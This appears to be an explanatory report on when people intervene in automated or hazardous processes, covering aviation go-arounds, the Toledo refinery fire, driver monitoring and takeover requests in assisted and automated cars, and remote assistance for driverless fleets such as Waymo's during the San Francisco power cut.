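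Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents, which seems too high. They cite a finding that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and apply it to the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing. Excursions are only about 33% of accidents, so preventing 83% of them would prevent about 27% of all accidents. They also cite an analysis with a figure above 80% for all approach and landing accidents, but they describe all these studies as somewhat subjective. Just over half of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so better compliance with the rule to go around from an unstable approach would not have prevented them.

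A go-around has risks of its own. Pilots reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing would be riskier. They also concede that the foundation's own criteria may call for go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

A survey of 2,340 pilots found that they considered the criteria for a stable approach unrealistic and had little awareness of the risks of landing from an unstable one. Both could be true, because a pilot who has landed safely from several slightly unstable approaches has good reason to think the limits are strict, but has learned almost nothing about an accident that might happen once in many thousands of landings. The survey relied on pilots' memories of past approaches, and a safe landing may make an approach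 seem less risky in hindsight.

The report recommends revising the limits so that pilots take them seriously, and having managers follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. It also gives priority to automatic alerts for unstable approaches, which it says could be the most effective measure. That is plausible, because crews would no longer have to judge their own flying. But most of these crews already had a clear rule and did not follow it, so an alert based on limits they consider unrealistic could become another nuisance.

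### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, who worked there as an operator and a trainee. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes nearly 24 hours of worsening problems during which people had several chances to stop.

The refinery's crude tower separated heated crude oil into products, including naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid. Most of the naphtha normally went through a gas plant to another unit, the hydrotreater, for further processing. The fuel gas drum, a vessel that supplied gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers, was not supposed to contain naphtha.

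The trouble began the evening before, when water built up in a drum at the top of the crude tower. The drum had a new gauge, which read 69% when the water began to overflow. The old one would have read 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference. The water spilled into the naphtha and raised the pressure downstream.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:13 a.m. | Relief valves near the hydrotreater open, and one shakes the pipes violently |
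| 7:48 | Outside operators ask to bypass the shaking section, but the coordinator does not agree at first |
| 7:55 | The coordinator agrees, but a leak has started beside the bypass valve and nobody can reach it |
| 8:12 | A small pipe breaks off and naphtha pours out without igniting; operators then shut down the hydrotreater and bypass the gas plant |
| About 10:00 | The pressure in the crude tower passes its alarm point, where it triggers an alarm that lasts about eight hours |
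| 3:00–4:00 p.m. | Managers and engineers meet and decide not to shut down the crude unit |
| 4:56 | A night-shift operator starts to cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the tower's feed |
| 5:41 | The drum at the top of the tower is nearly full, so an operator sends naphtha to the bypassed gas plant |
| 6:09 | The naphtha overflows from the gas plant into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:17 | A control-room operator tells the outside operators to check the drum, and then to drain it as fast as they can |
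| 6:27 | With naphtha in the furnaces, the coordinator orders the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6:39 | The brothers are releasing naphtha from the drum onto the ground |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | An operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

The afternoon meeting was the best opportunity to stop. By 3:00 p.m. the tower had exceeded its safe pressure eight times since the morning, and the level in the drum at the top had been above its highest alarm for about two hours. The participants considered shutting down the crude unit or putting it into circulation, which means recirculating the same oil at a lower temperature without adding more, but decided against both. One of them summarised the discussion in an email but never sent it, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone told the night shift about these options. The night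 coordinator said he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance.

Control-room operators received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of about 52 every ten minutes, which is about five times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. The high-priority alarm for a high level in the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m., but the operators received 55 alarms in the seven minutes before an operator responded to it. In the last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. This alarm showed where the naphtha was coming from, but investigators found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

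The men at the drum did not know that the control room had sent naphtha to the gas plant. Liquid in the drum was usually a water-based solution that does not burn, and the men may have thought they were draining that. A nearby gas detector sounded an alarm outdoors, but a configuration error had disabled the matching alarm in the control room.

After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure with fixed limits for the crude tower, including one for prolonged high pressure. The tower's pressure had gone above 38 pounds per square inch 11 times during the day shift, and twice before 11:00 a.m. The board concluded that the new procedure would have required shutdown or circulation before noon, long before the meeting. The existing pressure alarm was set lower and sounded for most of the day, but no procedure set a point at which the operators had to stop.

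This is strong evidence that a limit would have helped that day. It is weaker evidence that the refinery could easily have chosen the right limit beforehand, because the people who wrote the procedure already knew which reading had mattered. Still, loss of cooling in the tower was a foreseeable problem, and in 2019 the gas plant had overflowed into the same drum without causing a fire. The refinery investigated the overflow but added no automatic protection and did not effectively communicate the danger to its operators.

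The new owner now also measures alarm floods daily and reviews periods when a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The CSB accepted these changes in December 2024.

### Why stop-work authority was not enough

Under stop-work authority, any worker may halt a job or shut down a process that seems unsafe. The refinery already had such a policy, which gave all employees and contractors the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some operating procedures also gave qualified operators full authority to shut down a unit. Some workers told investigators that they had used this authority before.

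On the morning of the fire, about 25 minutes before the pipe broke, an outside operator warned by radio that the shaking was "going to tear something up" and asked for approval to close off the relief valve. The request was not unreasonable, because closing off a relief valve removes a protection against high pressure. A worker who has a general right to stop work may still not know which way of stopping is safe.

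In the evening, the control-room operators did not think they needed to stop. One told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he had seen the situation as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". Nobody had all the information. The people at the meeting had discussed a shutdown, the control room knew where it had sent the naphtha, and the outside operators could see that the drum was full. The coordinator later ordered a shutdown and called it "a very easy decision" because naphtha was already in the furnaces. By then real danger was almost certain, far beyond any sensible threshold for shutting down.

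The board describes stop-work authority as a last resort, because it requires one employee to disagree with a group during an emergency. It recommended a clearer policy and regular training, with an emphasis on using the authority during alarm floods. It also wanted engineered protection against overfilling that does not rely on anyone deciding to stop.

Such a policy is still worth having because it protects a worker who notices something no procedure covers. It also reduces the personal consequences of stopping, at least if managers visibly support people who stop needlessly. But it cannot help an operator who has misjudged the danger.

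### When people step in too readily

People do not always carry on too long. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to act as remote operators watching videos from small fleets of automated vehicles. When a vehicle stopped, they had to decide whether it was stuck and needed help from another operator. The screen showed how long the vehicle had been stationary and a short message about why. After ten seconds, the border around the video usually turned amber, meaning the vehicle had stopped but was expected to move again.

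In the last event for one vehicle in each trial, the researchers left the border unchanged even though the vehicle stayed still for much longer. Participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to overlook more of the vehicles that needed help. The amber border had apparently reassured participants that the vehicle understood its situation.

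Bogg and Birrell attribute the extra interventions partly to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when the screen did not show their progress.

Some of this has a simpler explanation. Green meant that a vehicle was moving, so a stationary vehicle whose border had not changed could have looked faulty. A needless intervention also did little harm, because participants only had to assign the vehicle to an imaginary colleague, so under the cost rule they were right to intervene on weak evidence. A needless stop has much more serious consequences for a pilot or a refinery operator, which may be why they tend to err towards carrying on.

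The experiment is small, and the change always came at the end of a trial, when participants may have been more tired or more practised. Still, it shows that a status alert can discourage action as well as prompt it. This is useful when the vehicle's assessment of its situation is correct but harmful when it is wrong, because the amber border also reduced interventions that were needed. The messages had a stronger effect than the border, with participants intervening 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and holding back 94% of the time when it did not.

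### Choosing between fixed limits and judgement

A fixed limit has advantages when people can foresee the danger and measure it. Engineers can choose the limit calmly, using data from many past events, and the operator does not have to defend her decision to stop. A limit also counters gradual shifts in what seems normal. At Toledo, each new pressure peak followed others that had done no obvious harm, but a written limit would have been the same for the eleventh peak as for the first.

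The rule is sometimes wrong. In 2017 the crew of an MD-83 rejected a take-off above V1 because a jammed elevator kept the nose from rising, and OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites the accident as proof that stopping so late can be right. The Dutch study judged about a third of the late rejections it examined to be correct, although some of those crews may have decided before V1. Carrying on can go wrong too. Rosenkrans (2013) describes a business jet accident and a serious incident with a large airliner in which the crews continued their take-offs in situations that common lists of risks did not cover. On an approach, a crew with a fire on board may be right to land even if the aircraft is slightly too fast. A rule that sent help to every vehicle stationary for 30 seconds would have interrupted many ordinary passenger stops.

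Rules can also fail because they cover too few situations. Before the fire, the Toledo refinery had a policy for abnormal situations, but it defined them with a short list that included the loss of an instrument in a safety system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the disturbances before the fire did not fit the definition, even though the control system could not cope with them. A limit on a general sign of trouble, such as repeated high pressure or hours of alarm flooding, would probably cover more cases than a longer list of causes.

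For a plant that can stop safely, the best arrangement is probably a fixed limit. Anyone may stop the process before it reaches the limit, but nobody may continue past it without approval from someone who is not running the unit and has no production target to meet. That person would also need to know the plant well, since the managers at Toledo were outside the control room and still chose to carry on.

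The same arrangement would be dangerous on a runway. Above V1 the crew has no time to ask anyone and stopping is usually the greater risk, so crews have to continue by default. They must still be allowed to stop if the aircraft is unsafe to fly, but they need more practice in recognising when it is. The Dutch study recommends training them on problems other than engine failure, which played no part in 82% of the late rejections after 1993.

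## Can a warning bring a driver back to the wheel in time?

Unlike an airliner's crew on the take-off run, who are watching the runway, a driver whose car steers itself may be looking at a phone. An alert then has to regain her attention before she can decide what to do. The time she needs depends partly on whether she was supposed to be watching the road.

With partial automation, also called level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and deal with anything the system misses. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. With conditional automation, or level 3, the driver may look away until the car gives a takeover request. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes one such system, which does the driving on motorway-type roads. A level 2 car therefore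 needs reminders that keep the driver watching the road, while a level 3 car needs to give its takeover request early enough for a driver who has been looking away to take control.

### How a car checks that the driver is watching

Some cars check only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, by measuring the small turning force, or torque, that they apply. Torque is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking, and a driver may be able to fool the sensor by attaching a weight to the wheel. Drivers can also go a long time without applying any force. On the trip that ended in a Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the sensor detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

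A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence because software can use it to track the driver's eyes and head. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how this worked in the first version of BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways.

| Time spent looking away without a break | What the driver gets |
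|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A message on the instrument panel, plus a chime unless she is looking at the panel |
| 8 seconds | The message and a chime, if she got only the message before |
| Longer | A continuous sound and an alert she can feel |
| Still no response | The car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop |

At 75 mph, a car travels about 170 metres in the five seconds before the first alert. The alerts then become steadily harder to ignore. But looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so a driver who keeps glancing up may never get an alert.

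### What drivers do about reminders

Mueller and colleagues (2025), whose study the NTSB cites, observed people driving on ordinary roads with level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel. Drivers got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. They seem to have treated the warning as a prompt to touch the wheel and then let go again. They may still have been watching the road with their hands off the wheel, which is a weakness of using hands to measure attention.

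Other studies that the NTSB cites did record where drivers looked, and found that people handled phones and other devices more, and looked away for longer, when using level 2 systems than when driving manually. Some of this difference may arise because drivers switch the system on along easy stretches of motorway, where it is also easier to look away. But Reagan and colleagues (2025) found more of this behaviour with a manufacturer's newer systems, which steer for longer without interruption, than with its older ones. That fits Endsley's argument that better automation makes the people supervising it less attentive.

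Many drivers do not think they are taking a risk. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The owners believed it was safer to do other things with the system on than while driving manually. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

These studies describe how people behave in cars that already give reminders, so they are weak evidence of how much the reminders help. A better test would compare similar drivers who get different reminders or none. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) studied a different remedy, a system that lets the driver share the steering. The car keeps to the middle of its lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, perhaps because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This remedy works only while their hands are on the wheel.

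### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The system was meant to drive a fixed route without help, but the operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down about six seconds before the crash.

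The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next from the car's recordings.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
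| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts that she will be in the car's path, with no room to steer around her, and starts a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

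The system detected the woman early but did not predict where she was going. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more abrupt change in braking than the design allowed, the system waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

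Even without the delay, the alert would probably not have saved the woman, because 1.2 seconds is very little time for an operator who is looking down. The lost second mattered more for braking, since each second at the system's limit takes about 16 mph off the car's speed once the brakes are fully on. The most serious technical failure came earlier, when the system tracked the woman for more than four seconds without detecting the danger.

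The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator, and rarely checked the videos that showed what operators were doing. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again.

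### The 2024 BlueCruise crashes

Ford's cars monitored the driver continuously, but two BlueCruise crashes in early 2024 killed three people. In both, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and needless braking could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this rule. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to respond reliably in these conditions. The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car.

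In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He got alerts to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before he hit a stopped car, which was about 270 metres ahead at the second alert. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen and glanced at the road three times, none longer than 0.4 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the system recorded him as attentive throughout. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The driver of a car ahead had changed lanes moments earlier to avoid the same stopped car.

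In Philadelphia, the driver was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was impaired by alcohol. She got one alert, 26 seconds before impact, and looked up. The system recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds, but a picture from its camera shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators tested a similar car with a phone held in the same position. Whenever the test driver looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen.

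Two crashes can't show whether BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that its users had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026. It is hard to calculate a crash rate from that figure because Ford does not reliably learn of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

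The crashes are better evidence about the monitoring, since the recordings show how each driver got past it. The problem is unlikely to be confined to Ford, because two US organisations that rate level 2 systems had both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors.

### Rules on driver monitoring

European requirements are stricter than US ones. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, whether the driver or the car is steering. A separate regulation from the United Nations sets minimum safety requirements for systems that the driver must supervise. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, reserves its top ratings for cars that track the driver's eyes, and its requirements go further than Ford's design did:

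| | BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Limit on repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Detects a phone held at the top of the wheel | No | Yes |

Under the three-second limit, the San Antonio driver's last alert would have come two to five seconds earlier, when he was at least 330 metres from the stopped car. The effect of the limit on repeated looks away is less certain, because it depends on whether he looked at the road for two seconds between his two alerts. If he did, the count would have restarted, and he might have reached ten seconds only just before the crash. If he did not, he would have reached the limit by the second alert, and his brief glances at the road afterwards would not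 have reset the count.

The US had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its report in March 2026. The board recommended that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alerts drivers early enough to minimise the time they spend looking away. It recommended that Ford make the same changes in its new vehicles. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one driver was impaired by alcohol, according to a news report by Shepardson. NHTSA said it had three investigations of BlueCruise pending. It had presented early results of its research on driver monitoring in November 2025, but had not proposed a standard.

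Pressure on the regulator has grown since. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September a member of Congress called for action on misuse of Tesla's systems. Later that month, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

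### A takeover request, step by step

In a level 3 car, the driver may look away, so the car has to handle sudden hazards itself and give the driver time to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. They may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

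The car must request a takeover whenever it is about to reach the limit of what it can handle. For a limit known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The driver can also trigger a request by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.

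| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Keep driving, show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and add a sound, a vibration or both; stop any film or other entertainment on its own displays |
| Within 4 seconds | Make the alert more urgent and include a signal the driver can feel |
| After at least 10 seconds | Start to stop the car if the driver has not taken over |
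| While stopping | Switch on the hazard lights, brake gently and keep telling her to take over |

The regulation calls the last stage a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes and reach somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres a second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared, it takes another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. If the driver never responds and the car does not slow down during the first ten seconds, it travels more than half a kilometre between the request and the stop.

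That distance is much too long for a sudden obstacle. At that speed, the sensors need to detect objects only 150 metres, or about four seconds, ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake by itself when a collision is imminent, with full force if necessary. In Tempe, the system relied on the operator when a collision was imminent.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, every 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if she does nothing for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. A driver who falls asleep could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the request and 55 before the car begins to stop, which is acceptable only if the car can drive safely throughout.

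### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of the time between a takeover request and the driver's response. Average times were shorter when the situation was more urgent and when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were also shorter with a sound or vibration than with a visual request or no request, which supports the UN's requirement for more than a visual signal. Times were longer when drivers were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

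The average response time is a poor guide to how much time drivers should be given. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a distracting task doubles both figures. At 130 km/h, the average driver would travel 108 metres before responding without the task and 217 metres with it. If the times follow a bell curve, almost no drivers would need more than ten seconds without the task, but about 9% would with it.

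Drivers may well be slower in everyday use than in these studies. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment. A driver on her fiftieth uneventful commute has less reason to expect a request to take over than a volunteer testing an automated car in a laboratory. Martens and Zhang also warn that the comparisons between studies show correlations, so some of the factors may not cause the differences.

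### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

A short takeover time doesn't always mean the driver took over safely. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into another car has a shorter takeover time than one who spends four seconds checking the mirrors and then changes lanes safely. Martens and Zhang stress that their meta-analysis measured only how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

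The task a driver is doing when a warning comes can delay her in taking the wheel, in understanding the traffic, or both. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies tasks by their visual, auditory, physical and mental demands. A driver watching a film on the car's display has her hands free and may reach the wheel quickly, but she has not seen the traffic. A driver holding a drink while watching the road needs longer to free her hands, but she already knows where the other vehicles are. Playing a game on a handheld phone is probably worse than either, because it occupies her eyes, hands and thoughts at once.

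If a driver responds to a request to take over only by holding the wheel, the UN regulation requires the car to confirm that she is also attentive, for example by checking that she is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. This check would catch a driver who takes the wheel while still reading, but it cannot establish that she understands what she sees. The driver can also take over by steering firmly enough.

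A driver who sees a hazard may still not act. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers noticed a hazard but expected the automated system to deal with it. A reminder to look at the road would not help such drivers, because they are already looking. They need to know that the car will not brake, but a level 2 car often cannot warn them because it has not detected the hazard.

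## What happens when a few people answer alerts from many machines?

A takeover request goes to the person in the driver's seat, but a driverless taxi has nobody there. When it cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request to remote staff who serve the whole fleet. How soon somebody answers depends on how many other cars need help at the same time.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends a request once an hour on average, and an answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of staff who are busy is:

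busy staff = requests per hour × hours per answer = 1,000 × 30/3,600 ≈ 8.3

Nine people could answer all the requests over an hour, but requests come at random and sometimes bunch together, so some have to wait. Delays can be calculated with Erlang's formula, which telephone engineers use to plan exchanges. With nine people, about three-quarters of requests would wait, for an average of 45 seconds. With 12 people, about 18% would wait, for an average of about eight seconds.

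If requests triple, to up to 3,000 an hour, the fleet needs 25 people to answer them. The team of 12 can answer 1,440 an hour, so at first the queue grows by 26 requests a minute. It later grows more slowly because cars waiting for an answer do not send new requests, but by then much of the fleet has stopped.

| Minutes after requests triple | Cars stopped | Wait for the next car that stops |
|---|---|---|
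| 5 | About 120 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | About 210 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | About 410 | 17 minutes |
| 60 | About 490 | 21 minutes |

If requests then returned to their normal rate, the team would still need about 43 minutes to clear the queue.

Such surges come from shared causes, such as a power cut, a network failure or an error in software that every car runs. If 1,000 cars sent requests independently, the hourly total would typically vary by only about 32 and would practically never reach 3,000. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few people for an event like this.

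### Supervising several robots

Robotics researchers use a similar calculation, called the fan-out model, to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Let N be the time a robot can work before it needs attention, and I the time a person takes to deal with it:

robots per operator = N/I + 1

If a robot can work alone for N = 90 seconds and then needs I = 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage N/I + 1 = 4 robots. Later researchers added the time W that a robot spends waiting because the operator is busy with another robot or is still working out what has gone wrong with this one. The formula then becomes N/(I + W) + 1, so with a wait of 30 seconds, the same person can manage only two or three robots. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which counting waiting time reduced the number of vehicles an operator could manage by 36% to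 67%.

Bahodi and colleagues also tested whether warnings help. People with no special experience watched simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds a robot strayed from its planned path, and it might stop completely if it did not get back. Each participant did the task with three robots and with six, both with and without warnings in a list beside the map.

Participants were more likely to look at alerts when the screen showed them explicitly, and the difficulty of the task affected how willing they were to let the robots act by themselves. These findings are about attention and attitudes, so they do not establish that warnings let one person manage more robots. The experiment also deliberately avoided queues. Problems came at the same rate with three robots as with six, so participants with six robots had more places to look but did not have to solve more problems.

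People may also be less willing to help a robot after seeing it fail. In another experiment that Bahodi and colleagues cite, 81.3% of participants helped a robot they had not seen fail, but only 59.4% helped after seeing it make two major errors. Paid remote staff have to respond anyway, though they may take less care with a car that keeps sending needless requests.

### How driverless vehicles get help

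In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies are some of the most detailed public accounts of this practice, although the companies wrote them to reassure a critic.

Aurora operates driverless trucks. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's staff can give a truck information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot drive it. The truck follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

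Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities. The company explained in its reply that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could proceed confidently without it. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or occupied. For others, the remote worker suggests a path around an obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against its surroundings and can reject or delay it, for instance because a cyclist is about to cross the path. Workers answer within seconds on average, and the car resolves the great majority of requests before anyone answers. After each request, the worker returns to a pool and takes the next one, which may come from any car.

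Remote staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, use a tool that shows the car's planned actions and what it sees and hears. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, or 2.8 per car. The real limit is probably lower, because staff are allowed to answer only the kinds of request Waymo has certified them to handle.

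Outsiders cannot work out how close Waymo usually comes to its limit. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on their replies. That is a serious omission, because calculating how many people a fleet needs starts with the number of requests.

The senator's report focuses more on the connection delay, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds each way, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters much less for advice, which takes a person several seconds to give, whereas a long queue can add many minutes. According to its reply, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can manage queues by adding people, transferring requests to another centre or taking robotaxis out of service.

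### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

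Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's public utilities regulator:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights go dark, but the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests rise well above their usual level and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots |
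| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11:00 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo said some of the stops were due to traffic or other drivers rather than dark signals.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gave a higher figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. It seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

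The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they handled most of them well, but at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to calls on its phone line for emergency crews. Its representatives would not say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

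Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a post for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which staff answer therefore matters. If six cars are stuck in a line, staff may free all six by answering the first, but answering the fourth won't help until the cars ahead have moved. Smith warned that this is hard to manage if a company treats each car as independent.

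Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline largely supports him, because requests were far above normal for almost an hour before Waymo suspended the service. But Waymo had also designed the cars to wait at a dark signal until somebody answered. The cars can pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, but that would not have helped much if the connection was working and the staff were too busy.

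Waymo has since started alerting its managers when requests about broken traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This second change is especially useful because one decision can replace hundreds of nearly identical answers, much like grouping the alarms that come from a single fault in a refinery. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the area.

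### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff can also answer promptly but wrongly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The car stopped and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, all apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus.

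The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. That seems right, at least for this kind of question. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but this car had little basis for rejecting the answer because it needed help to determine whether the bus's signals were active.

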